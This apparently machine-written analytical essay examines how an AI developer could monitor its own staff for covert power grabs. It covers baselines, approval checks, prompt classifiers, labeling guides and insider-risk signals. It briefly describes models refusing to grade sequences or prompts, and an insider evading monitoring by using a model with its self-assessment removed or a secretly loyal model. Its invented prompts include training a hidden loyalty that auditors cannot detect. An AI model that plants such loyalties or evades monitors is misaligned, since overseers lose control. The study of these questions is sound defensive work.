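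Comparing someone in an unusual role with the wrong people can produce an alert every week. Reviewers learn to close these alerts, and eventually somebody proposes exempting the person. Suppose 20 leaders at the example company each trigger one false alert a week. Reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts in a five-day week, so exempting the leaders would free 2% of that capacity, but the company would stop monitoring some of the people most able to seize power.

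The opposite error is to widen the baseline until the alerts stop. If a leader's normal range covers everything from a week on holiday to a week of intensive testing, almost nothing will fall outside it. The company still appears to monitor the leader, so this error may be harder to notice than an open exemption.

In theory, a rare role does not by itself raise a person's score in Facade, because the score depends on whether an act fits the person's contacts. However, a founder who works with every team might seem to have a reason to open almost anything. Facade also ignores meetings marked private or confidential, which are probably a large share of an executive's calendar.

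Fraud by leaders tends to last longer. Owners and executives committed the fraud in 16% of the cases that ACFE studied, with a median loss of $475,000 and a median duration of 23 months before detection. For ordinary employees, the medians were $50,000 and 8 months. Weaker monitoring may be one reason, but executives also control more money and have more ways to hide what they do.

### Alternatives for people without peers

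When someone has no peers, the easiest substitute is to compare them with their own history. This can't reveal misuse that began before the records did, and for people who work irregularly, it treats a wide range of behavior as normal.

Pooling combines a person's records with those of a larger group, as in the formula for new hires. If a founder's job differs from those of other executives, the company shouldn't adjust the founder's average toward theirs, but it can still use the group's data to estimate how much the founder's activity varies. For example, if most researchers' weekly computing use varies by about 20% of their average, 20% is a reasonable first guess for a researcher with only six weeks of data. The guess will be poor for someone whose work is more irregular than everyone else's.

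A company could also compare a chief executive with earlier holders of the post. This doesn't help with a founder, who has no predecessors. Even with two predecessors, the group would have only three people, and the largest possible score would be 1.15. The predecessors' records may also predate AI agents. If a predecessor misused the models, the comparison would make the same misuse look normal.

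An organization can check a person's activity against their declared purpose even if they have no peers. The chemist's downloads were large and unrelated to his research, and his employer could have checked whether they were related even if he had been its only chemist. This method adds paperwork because people must describe their work precisely and update the description when plans change. The check fails if the purpose is vague or the approver is a subordinate.

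Finally, a company can require everyone, whatever their rank, to have a matching approval before loading a model without its usual refusals, changing log settings or copying weights. This rule works as well for one person as for 4,000, and most of its false alarms will come from missing paperwork, which reviewers can resolve quickly. But rules miss misuse that nobody anticipated, so they can't replace the other methods.

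The CERT handbook's cases support applying rules to senior and specialist staff. A routine audit found that a shipping company executive had stolen more than $500,000 through inflated and false invoices. In another case, a government network administrator was the only person with the network's passwords and refused to authorize other administrators. After he also refused to hand over the passwords, the organization lost access to its main network for nearly two weeks. He claimed he had followed standard security practice. A rule requiring a second administrator would have limited his control and given the organization someone to compare him with.

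Leaders often want exceptions to security rules. In a survey by the security company Ivanti, 49% of top executives had asked to bypass a security measure in the past year, according to ITPro's *Exec security habits are shockingly bad compared to average workers*. TechRadar's *Could your CEO be the weakest link* reports that 62% of senior leaders in another company's survey admitted using unapproved AI tools, twice the share among staff who don't make decisions. Both surveys come from vendors, but if the pattern is right, a rule against every unapproved tool would flag most leaders and reveal little about any of them. The strictest rules should therefore cover only a few serious acts. The company should log each exception it grants like any other approval and count how many each person has.

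### A researcher on a unique project

Suppose only one researcher at the example company builds small models with secret loyalties to test ways of detecting them. The approval allows 6,000 GPU-hours a week for 12 weeks, starting from a small public model. The researcher has averaged 5,000 GPU-hours a week over the first six weeks, with an estimated standard deviation of 1,000 from pooling. The company's 40 other researchers average 800 a week, with a standard deviation of 500.

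| Week | GPU-hours | Score against other researchers | Score against own history | Compared with the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,400 | 9.2 | 0.4 | Matches |
| 8 | 9,000 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 3,000 GPU-hours over the limit |
| 9 | 4,800 | 8.0 | −0.2 | Wrong starting model |

The peer comparison produces an alert every week, so it is useless here. Comparing the researcher with their own history correctly flags week 8 as unusual, but they were only repeating a failed experiment. In week 9 the amount of computing is normal, but the job started from the weights of the company's next product.

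Only the comparison with the approval detects this. The explanation could be a mistyped setting, an unrecorded new stage of the project, or an attempt to put a secret loyalty into a model that customers will use. A reviewer should ask about it the same day and check where the finished model went.

### A chief executive

The example company's chief executive and five other executives make a group of six, in which the largest possible score is 2.04, so a threshold of 3 never triggers an alert. Comparing the chief executive with all staff can trigger one every week. If employees open files from an average of five projects a week, with a standard deviation of 4, a chief executive who opens files from 40 each week scores 8.75 every time.

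Comparing people with their own history produces fewer alerts. The chief executive types 150 prompts in an average week, with a standard deviation of 90 because of travel and board meetings. If one week's total is 180, including 30 prompts to a copy of the newest model without its usual refusals, the score is only 0.3 standard deviations above the average.

A rule that applies to everyone would raise an alert at the first of those 30 prompts, unless somebody who doesn't report to the chief executive had approved the use. The chief executive may have been preparing a demonstration for the board, and a reviewer could check this with the organizers. The alert should also go to someone the chief executive can't overrule.

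The same rule would miss a chief executive who used the ordinary assistant and the usual number of prompts to plan how to take control of a government agency. Detecting that would require examining the content of the prompts.

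## Classifying the content of staff prompts for illegitimate power-seeking

Illegitimate power-seeking means trying to gain, use or keep power through unfair methods or in ways that escape outside checks. A content classifier is software that sorts text into categories, here grouping prompts by how strongly they suggest such an attempt. The main difficulty is judging what is illegitimate, because companies and their staff seek influence every day, mostly by lawful means.

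### Three tests of legitimacy

A monitoring team could start from a definition that Anthropic has published. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. They want Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and they propose judging each request by process, accountability and transparency.

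Power passes the process test if someone gains it by methods widely recognized as fair, such as building better products, forming voluntary alliances or winning elections, and fails if they gain it through fraud, coercion, deception or getting around legal limits. It passes the accountability test if courts, elections, the press or other institutions can still check it. The transparency test is whether someone acts openly or relies on concealment, though Askell and Carlsmith note that secrecy is not always a bad sign. They also consider how much power is involved, whether the harm could be reversed, and whether most of the people affected would endorse the action.

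Their examples of illegitimate acts include rigging elections, planning a coup, persecuting journalists, blackmailing officials, hiding product risks from regulators, and inserting hidden loyalties into AI systems.

Askell and Carlsmith wrote these tests for a model that is deciding whether to help. A lobbyist loses a few minutes if Claude wrongly refuses, but a colleague may start reading their messages if a monitoring system wrongly flags them, so the company needs stronger evidence to flag someone than Claude needs to refuse. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some specialized ones, which an insider may most want to use.

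### Where reasonable people would disagree

Suppose the example company drafts an amendment and a senator introduces it. Lobbying is legal, and the legislature still has to vote. People grading the request may disagree about whether the company is taking part in politics or writing its own rules without voters knowing who wrote the text.

Competition is just as hard to judge. If a developer buys most of next year's supply of AI chips, it may be preparing for demand or trying to keep chips from its rivals. Lawyers can disagree about such a purchase even after reading all the documents, and a classifier may have only one prompt to judge from.

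Government contracts can fail the transparency test for good reasons. The public can't read a classified contract, but a legislative committee may oversee it. People also disagree about whether a government that depends on one company's models can still hold that company to account.

In corporate control, the tests can give conflicting results. A founder who holds shares with extra votes may have gained them fairly, since investors accepted the terms, but nobody can vote the founder out. A company preparing a takeover bid keeps it secret because news of the bid would raise the target's share price.

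The law settles only some of these cases. Askell and Carlsmith warn that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and that new laws could make such concentrations more likely. But if a company lets its monitoring team treat lawful conduct as illegitimate, the team's politics will strongly influence how it classifies prompts.

Critics have questioned Anthropic's authority to draw these lines. An essay in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI behavior lies. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that the document says little about holding Anthropic accountable. Both criticisms apply more strongly to staff monitoring, because the executives who approve the definition are among the people it should cover. A company can partly answer them by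 publishing its definition and having outsiders review it.

### A labeling guide with five grades

A labeling guide defines how people or a model should grade each prompt. The guide below has five grades because a yes-or-no label would force labelers to guess in disputed cases.

| Grade | Meaning | What the text contains | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to power | Nothing about influence or control | Nothing |
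| 1 | Ordinary influence | A recognized method, with outside checks still in place | Nothing |
| 2 | Unclear | A sensitive goal or target, but no clear method or authority | Stores the grade and compares it with other sessions |
| 3 | Probably illegitimate | Deception, evasion of the law or removal of a check | Sends it to a reviewer |
| 4 | Flagrant | The same as grade 3, with large or hard-to-reverse effects | Sends it for urgent review |

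Three rules make the grades more consistent. Labelers grade the request, not the person's character. They quote the words that justify any grade above 1. Secrecy alone can't raise a prompt above grade 2, because much legitimate work is confidential.

Here is how the guide might apply to six invented prompts.

| Who asks | Prompt | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analyst | "Draft a memo asking Senate staff to exempt small models from the licensing bill." | 1 | A request to leave out known risks would make it 3 |
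| Safety researcher | "List ways a small group at an AI company could take control of a government, so we can test our monitoring." | 2 | An approved project would make it 1 |
| Security tester | "Check which accounts on this defense ministry website still use the default password." | 2 | A contract with the ministry would make it 1, and its known absence would make it 3 |
| Executive | "We want enough shares in a chip supplier to control its board. Keep this confidential until we announce the bid." | 1 | A plan to hide the shares from regulators would make it 3 |
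| Contracts manager | "Write a clause that lets us replace the agency's model without telling anyone there." | 3 | If the clause covers only urgent security fixes, it could be 1 |
| Senior engineer | "Train the next model to put the chief executive's interests first, and make sure our auditors can't tell." | 4 | An approved test on a model that the company will never release would make it 1 |

For five of the six, a document outside the transcript could lower or confirm the grade. The classifier therefore serves mainly to flag prompts for which a person or a program should look for that document.

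People will still disagree about the grades. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 language models respond to requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. Annotators judged whether the model had refused in 60 of the responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Legitimacy is harder to judge than refusal, so a company should expect lower agreement on it. Two people should grade each test prompt separately, and the company should record their disagreements instead of just averaging the grades.

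Grade 2 also makes error rates ambiguous, because a prompt stored for later comparison is neither cleared nor flagged. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector for malicious instructions that could allow each item, block it, or refer it to a person. The same run had a false-positive rate of 11.70% or 1.51%, and a recall of 94.77% or 0.80%, depending on how referrals were counted. The detector referred 68.5% of all traffic, and this workload is not apparent from those four rates. A company should therefore report how many prompts receive each grade and how many reach a reviewer.

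### Keyword rules, trained classifiers and written criteria

Keyword rules are the simplest way to search prompts. Suppose the example company flags any prompt containing "control", "government" or "password". Of the six prompts above, the rule would flag those from the researcher, the tester and the executive, who probably all have good explanations. It would miss those from the contracts manager and the engineer. A longer list would catch more concerning prompts but also flag more innocent ones. Keywords work better for rare, specific terms, such as the code name of a restricted model.

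A classifier trained on prompts labeled by people or other models can catch phrasing that no keyword list includes, and a small one needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, which blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. They also found that when replies were judged together with the prompts that produced them, rather than separately, testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. Judging the two together would probably help in staff monitoring too, since a vague prompt can produce a very specific plan.

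The drawback is that a trained classifier reproduces its labelers' judgments, including their mistakes. If they marked every mention of a coup as suspicious, the classifier will flag the safety researcher every day. Changing the policy also requires relabeling the data and retraining the classifier.

A language model can instead read the labeling guide and grade each prompt against it. The company can revise the guide and use the new version the same day, and the model can quote the words behind each grade. This approach costs more to run, and the model's answers depend on who writes its instructions. In *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. The experiment did not involve monitoring, but it is a good reason to log every change to the guide and require a second person's approval.

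Some models also refuse to do the grading. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models screened biological sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% and 37.6%. Counting refusals as detections, instead of leaving them out, changed the share of toxins caught by about a factor of ten. A model might likewise decline to grade a prompt that contains a plan for a coup. The company should record "declined to grade" as a separate result and send those prompts to a different model.

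The assistant's own refusals would make a poor detector. Martorell and colleagues wrote requests that named no method, so most would be grade 2 at worst under the guide above. The models still refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, compared with 20.3% of a comparison set that shifted no power, such as requests for dark fiction. Refusal rates for requests about power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so a refusal is better evidence of which model someone used than of what they intended. The requests about power would be useful for testing whether a classifier flags mere ambition.

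Anthropic now uses a method that combines training with a language model's judgment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies that prompts the model to assess the conversation. The assessment includes the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This adds less than 2% to the computing cost because the model has already processed the conversation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

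凤凰网 also reports an experiment in which Anthropic left out all training examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, and the model's recall on the missing category hardly fell. This is encouraging for power-seeking, where training examples are scarce, but power-seeking has a much less settled definition than fraud. The method also depends on the model that held the conversation. If an insider uses a copy with the assessment step removed, or a model that is secretly loyal to them, the company needs a separate classifier.

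### Why evidence has to be gathered across sessions

A single prompt rarely contains both a goal and a method. Suppose a director at the example company makes these requests over about three months.

| Day | Request | Grade alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which officials approve software for the national police? | 1 |
| 20 | How does our police contract handle model updates? | 1 |
| 45 | Who can turn off transcript logging? | 2 |
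| 70 | How could a model learn to defer to one named person? | 2 |
| 95 | Can we ship an update before the auditors return? | 2 |

None of these would reach a reviewer on its own. Together they justify a discreet look, because they would fit a plan to give the police a model with a secret loyalty. They would also fit the work of a director who manages the police contract, answers privacy questions and is late with a release. A sensible next step would be to check the director's duties and approvals.

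Anthropic sells a system that combines evidence in this way. The service, announced in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, stores records of a customer's AI use in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of recent records. Anthropic explains that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

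*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that reached public beta in November. The article cites an attack on about 50 organizations in which one AI agent handed parts of the work to others and saved stolen passwords for later sessions. When the service finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can load into its existing alert software. The case contains no prompts or replies, and Anthropic's staff do not review it because many customers restrict who may see legal or medical material.

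An AI developer could copy much of this design for its own staff. Leaving the text out of the alert limits how many people read a colleague's prompts. For power-seeking, though, the grade often depends on the exact wording, so reviewers would need to open the transcript more often than for a stolen password.

The service's published targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, but Anthropic does not mention political power. Its announcement includes no error rates. Because alerts go to the customer, a customer's chief executive might have authority over everyone who receives them.

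The length of the window matters a lot for slow misuse. Anthropic has not disclosed that length, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, though the company's earlier policy was to keep data for 30 days. A 30-day window would never contain more than two of the director's five requests. The self-assessment system uses an even shorter period. 凤凰网 reports that it groups flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. This is much better for detecting a busy criminal operation than an insider who spreads out requests.

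Keeping every transcript for years would solve this but create a large store of private material. A company could instead delete most transcripts after a few months and keep the grades, dates and one-line reasons for longer. It should then count the different kinds of act a person has asked about, not the number of prompts, since ten questions about the same bill are not ten independent signs.

### Measured false-positive rates

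Most published figures for misuse classifiers come from Anthropic and concern its customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the weapons filter that Cunningham and colleagues later improved.

| System | Date of publication | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weapons filter | January 2025 | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
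| Improved weapons filter | January 2026 | Customer traffic, without blocking anything | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Self-assessment | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 conversations | 1% false positives |

The two figures for weapons filters count every flag or added refusal, including any correct ones. Because real weapons requests are rare, most of the flags were probably false, so the figures are close to false-positive rates. Zhang and colleagues chose the 1% figure for self-assessment as a threshold. At that threshold, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that both models missed.

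If the example company ran these systems on its 2 million daily sessions, a rate of 0.05% would produce 1,000 flags and a rate of 1% would produce 20,000, but its reviewers can handle only 200. Even the system with the best published rate would therefore need a second automated check, such as a comparison with approvals.

False positives have been a problem even for a topic as narrow as biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

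A good rate on customer traffic also provides no information about people the classifier doesn't cover. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors for 11 months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Why results for biological weapons do not carry over

Few employees at an AI developer have any reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a classifier can treat the topic itself as evidence of misuse. Influence and control, however, are everyday topics for anyone who works in policy, law, sales or management.

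The innocent prompts in a test therefore matter as much as the harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports how much more often several filters blocked harmful prompts than innocent ones. For one filter, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary innocent prompts and 22 with innocent prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, so its false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult set. Another filter's false-positive rate rose by only nine points, so a company has to test the classifier it plans to use.

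Suppose staff at the example company type 200,000 prompts a day, and 2% of them concern lobbying, contracts, rivals or corporate control. Suppose also that a classifier wrongly flags 5% of these prompts but only 0.05% of the rest, which is the rate the improved weapons filter might have.

| Type of prompt | Prompts a day | False-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| About influence or control | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
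| Everything else | 196,000 | 0.05% | 98 |
| All | 200,000 | 0.15% | 298 |

Two-thirds of the false alerts would come from 2% of the prompts, and those alerts would fall on the same few teams week after week. The company-wide false-alert rate of 0.15% would not show this.

Labelers are also more likely to disagree about power-seeking than about weapons. Experts can usually agree on whether an answer would help someone culture a dangerous virus, but they may never agree on whether a company's purchase of chips was fair. Part of a power-seeking classifier's apparent error will therefore be disagreement among its labelers.

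Finally, nobody has a collection of real covert power grabs to test on. Other political misuse is better documented. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) is a test built from more than 2,100 real information operations, in which authoritarian states tried to sway opinion in other countries, and it is updated weekly with new claims. A team looking for power grabs has to invent its cases, and its classifier may learn the habits of whoever wrote them.

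Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 forum post, says that detectors must handle harmful content that may be completely new, and that outsiders can't examine the monitoring systems of leading AI companies. If a developer announces a low false-positive rate for power-seeking, readers should therefore check how many of the innocent test prompts came from policy, legal and executive staff.

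### Testing the labels for political bias

A biased classifier would grade the same conduct differently depending on which side it helped. A prompt about winning over legislators might get a 1 if the cause were popular at the company and a 2 if it were not. Over a year, staff with minority views would come to look more suspicious than colleagues who did the same work.

Askell and Carlsmith want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, but a company still has to check. It can write pairs of prompts that are identical except for the party, country or cause, and count how often the grade changes. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first version gets a flag, and c the number in which only the second does. Martorell and colleagues use this measure of direction:

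(b − c) / (b + c)

The direction is 0 if the flags that fall on only one version of a pair are split equally between the two versions, and 1 or −1 if they all fall on the same version. Suppose the example company tests 400 pairs that differ only in the political party the user supports. The classifier flags both versions of 60 pairs, only the party A version of 30, and only the party B version of 10. The direction is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5. If the classifier were neutral, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tests. The overall flag rates, 22.5% for party A and 17.5% for party B, look much closer.

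Martorell and colleagues found a national bias in how models refuse requests that shift power. When they swapped the countries of the user and the person who would lose power, models were somewhat less likely to refuse if the person losing power was on the American side. Both American and Chinese models leaned this way. Overall refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the paired comparison was important. Swapping two neutral countries had no effect beyond chance, nor did swapping nationalities in requests that shifted no power. A company should include both controls, because without them it could mistake random variation, or a general dislike of some country, for a bias about power.

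The effect of language needs separate testing. Each model in *PowerBench* refused prompts in some languages more than in others, but those languages varied by model, so an average over several models would hide the problem. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a test for political patterns in refusals that uses English, Chinese and French. French helps separate effects specific to Chinese from those that arise in any language other than English. A developer with offices in several countries could translate its test prompts in the same way.

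A classifier may also give higher grades to people who work through AI agents than to people who type the same request themselves. In *PowerBench*, the odds that a model refused a power-related request about doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and a classifier may share this tendency.

Swapped pairs can't detect a bias in the guide. Suppose an employee asks for help organizing a petition against a military contract, and a manager asks for help persuading staff to accept it. A guide that classifies the petition as a threat to the company and the manager's request as ordinary work will produce the same unfair grades whatever the contract or country. The monitoring system would then give leaders a list of their critics, and Askell and Carlsmith count surveillance of dissidents as an illegitimate use of power. Employees who disagree with management should help label the test prompts,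 and the company should grade petitions, complaints and reports to regulators as 0 or 1 unless the text describes a separate unlawful act.

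## Deciding whether to use personality and workplace stress as warning signs

When a prompt could come from either a researcher or a plotter, a reviewer may want to know more about the person who typed it. Insider-risk teams often collect information on signs such as anger, debt, heavy drinking and quarrels with a manager, because many past attackers were visibly troubled. An AI developer has to decide whether to combine these signs with its logs, and whether they would reveal anything about the leaders most able to attempt a covert power grab.

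### The critical path

A widely used model by Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, divides an insider's path to attacking their employer into four elements. The path starts with predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition that affects judgment, a difficult personality, a record of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary. Stressors, such as a bad performance review, a death in the family, or debt, then put pressure on these weaknesses. The person begins to behave in concerning ways, such as arguing with coworkers or violating security rules. Finally, the organization responds badly, ignoring the behavior or reacting so harshly that it makes things worse.

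Shaw and Sellers apply this to Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a very large number of classified records in 2010. Manning had a disrupted childhood, knew hackers, struggled in the Army, and reacted violently to counseling about job performance. The Army took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to classified systems.

According to Shaw and Sellers, the risk grows as these elements accumulate, but very few employees have all four, and good management can take someone off the path. They suggest scoring each element and comparing the total with those of known offenders, though they acknowledge that the ability to predict who will act is not well established. They also claim, less cautiously, that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That claim is nearly impossible to refute because an investigator who looks hard enough after an arrest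 can find a weakness in almost anyone.

### Turning behavior into a score

Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, built a scoring system from similar ideas at a US government laboratory. They asked human-resources specialists how many of about 4,000 employees would show severe cases of each of 12 signs in a year, and how much each sign should raise concern if it appeared alone.

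| Sign | Staff per year, out of 4,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement | 100 | 0.40 |
| Disregard for authority | 300 | 0.34 |
| Disengagement | 160 | 0.31 |
| Difficulty accepting criticism | 240 | 0.28 |
| Trouble managing anger | 76 | 0.26 |
| Stress | 120 | 0.20 |
| Self-centeredness | 400 | 0.18 |
| Poor performance | 80 | 0.16 |
| Personal issues that interfere with work | 320 | 0.14 |
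| Confrontational behavior | 252 | 0.12 |
| Lack of dependability | 152 | 0.06 |
| Unexplained absence | 40 | 0.06 |

Twelve signs, each present or absent, can occur in 4,096 combinations, too many for anyone to judge one at a time. The specialists rated 110 invented employees, and software used their ratings to estimate the risk for the remaining combinations. The result is a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of one thing from the others linked to it. If nobody knows whether an employee shows a sign, the network uses how common that sign usually is.

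To test the network, ten other staff, mostly from human resources, each sorted 24 invented cases by how worrying they found them. The network explained about 60% of the variation in their scores. A plain weighted sum explained 59%, and a simple count of the signs explained 25%. The ten staff disagreed widely about some cases. Their scores for one stressed and disengaged employee ranged from 1 to 74 on a scale of about 1 to 100.

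The network's scores fell into two clusters, and Greitzer and colleagues suggest that the gap between them could be the threshold for closer monitoring. Everyone above the gap had at least one of the first five signs in the table. About 800 of the 4,000 staff would cross the threshold each year if those signs occurred independently, and 300 would even if the signs overlapped as much as possible.

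A later and much longer list, SOFIT (Sociotechnical and Organizational Factors for Insider Threat), has 271 factors about individuals, from deleting audit logs to poor time management, and 49 about organizations. *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, 2019) reports how experts weigh these factors. Thirteen experts rated 202 of the factors, and seven of the experts then ranked 45 invented cases each. The table shows how strongly some groups of factors moved a case up the ranking, where 0 means no effect.

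| Group of factors | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Unusual data transfers | 0.33 |
| Major security violations | 0.31 |
| Attitude | 0.23 |
| Disloyalty | 0.21 |
| Behavioral health issues | 0.07 |
| Personality dimensions | 0.02 |
| "Dark triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy) | 0.02 |
| Radical beliefs | 0.00 |

The experts cared most about what people did with data and systems, and personality made almost no difference to their rankings. That is good reason to doubt that a personality score would add much to a company's logs. But both studies measured agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and neither tested whether the signs predict real attacks.

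### Case studies without innocent colleagues

Much of the evidence that attackers are troubled comes from studies of people who were caught. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002 in *Insider Threat Study*, a report for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT group. They found that 85% of the saboteurs had a grievance beforehand, usually about work, and that 80% had already drawn attention for behavior such as lateness, arguments or poor performance. In 92% of cases, an event or series of events set off the attack, most often the loss of a job.

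Shaw and Sellers report similar patterns among spies. In a study of 24 people convicted of espionage in the United States, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. But figures in this field can change when later publications repeat them. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical information systems. In Keeney and colleagues' cases, 59% of the saboteurs were former staff or contractors, and employers had fired 48% of those, or about 28% of all the saboteurs.

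Even accurate figures of this kind can't show how likely someone with a given sign is to be a saboteur. Of the 49 saboteurs, 96% were men. Flagging every man would have caught nearly all of them, along with a large share of innocent staff. To judge how useful a sign is, we also need to know how common it is among comparable innocent people, which Keeney and colleagues do not report. A grievance would be about four times as common among saboteurs as among innocent colleagues if 20% of those colleagues had one, but only 1.4 times as common if 60% did. In either case, nearly everyone with a grievance would be innocent because sabotage is so rare.

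The choice of cases also affects the results. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and they warn that these cases may not represent the many incidents that organizations keep private. People who quarrel openly before an attack are probably easier to identify afterward, so quiet attackers may be missing. The study also left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so it is not surprising that 84% of the rest wanted revenge.

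The critical path's developers have since run a small pilot study comparing known offenders with employees in good standing. The offenders had higher average scores. This is better evidence than studying offenders alone, but the offenders came from archived cases whose outcomes were already known, and a difference in averages does not show how many innocent people would exceed a given threshold.

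### An ambitious leader on the critical path

Suppose the head of research at the example company plans to build a secret loyalty into the next model. This person is well paid, admired and recently promoted.

The critical path begins with predispositions, and the head of research may show none that stand out. There is no diagnosis or arrest record, and meetings with ministers and generals are part of the job. The head of research is confident and impatient with rules, but the board may have promoted this person partly for those traits. At Greitzer and colleagues' laboratory, severe self-centeredness was thought to be common among senior staff.

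An insider may also act without a stressor. The saboteurs in the case studies mostly acted after losing something, but a leader might act because things are going well, for example when a much more capable model becomes available and few others can use it yet. A record of workplace grievances would not show this kind of opportunity.

Concerning behavior is also harder to recognize in senior staff. An executive who skips meetings seems busy, and one who argues with colleagues may seem demanding. If the head of research appears to break a security rule, the company may already have granted an exception.

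The last element assumes that a manager could notice the problem and respond. Greitzer and colleagues intended managers to record the signs, but subordinates are unlikely to record that their boss disregards authority. The resulting score could wrongly reassure a reviewer. If nobody assesses the head of research, the network relies on how common each sign is and produces a roughly average score. If an assistant marks every sign as absent, the score will be even lower.

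When the warning signs concern a chief executive, only the board can respond, and it may depend on the chief executive for information. Dolan (2024), in *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*, describes research in which narcissistic chief executives steered board discussions toward risk, particularly when they also chaired the board. Influencing a debate about business risk is very different from hiding a plot, but the research shows that a board's judgment may not be independent of the person it oversees.

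Some leaders do have grievances. Shaw and Sellers give the example of Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780 after war injuries, debts, lawsuits and a reprimand from George Washington. Washington apparently did not know how disaffected Arnold had become, and was unconcerned when Arnold asked suspicious questions about American spies. A chief executive who expects the board to remove them could be under similar pressure. Arnold's case fits the critical path well, although he had a superior who could have acted, and he joined an existing enemy instead of trying to take control himself.

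The most useful part of the model for detecting a covert power grab is its account of how insiders prepare. Shaw and Sellers write that insiders seldom act without planning, which may involve research, recruiting helpers, acquiring resources, rehearsing or gaining access. Shaw later added "crime scripts", the typical steps insiders take to carry out an act, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*. An ambitious leader would need to take many of the same steps, even if they were content. In Keeney and colleagues' cases, 62% of the saboteurs made plans and 37% did so noticeably. Other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, so a company should also give staff a safe way to report what they hear.

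### Narcissism and misconduct among chief executives

Research on executives, much of which concerns narcissism, might seem more relevant than research on angry system administrators. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, 2024) describes narcissism as a grandiose but fragile sense of self, combined with entitlement and a need for admiration.

*Narcissism and Leadership*, in which Grijalva, Harms and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies, found that narcissistic people are more likely to become leaders but are no more effective once they do. Extraversion explained the link between narcissism and becoming a leader. A detector that treated narcissism as suspicious would therefore tend to flag the kind of people organizations promote, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

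*CEO Bright and Dark Personality* examined misconduct directly. Trained raters scored the personalities of 259 chief executives from videos. Some of the executives had been involved in well-publicized scandals. The study found "some support" for links between personality and fraud, excessive risk-taking and sexual misconduct. Unlike the sabotage study, it had a comparison group. But it would have counted executives as innocent if their misconduct never became public, and personality may also affect whether misconduct becomes public. The researchers also chose executives partly because of their scandals, so the proportion of offenders in the sample can't show how often executives with a given personality commit misconduct.

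Other studies infer narcissism from indirect signs. *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists measures such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, the size of their signature, and their pay relative to the next-highest-paid executive. Studies using such measures sometimes link narcissism to worse acquisitions, lower-quality earnings and excessive pay. The link to excessive pay is partly circular if high relative pay is also used to measure narcissism.

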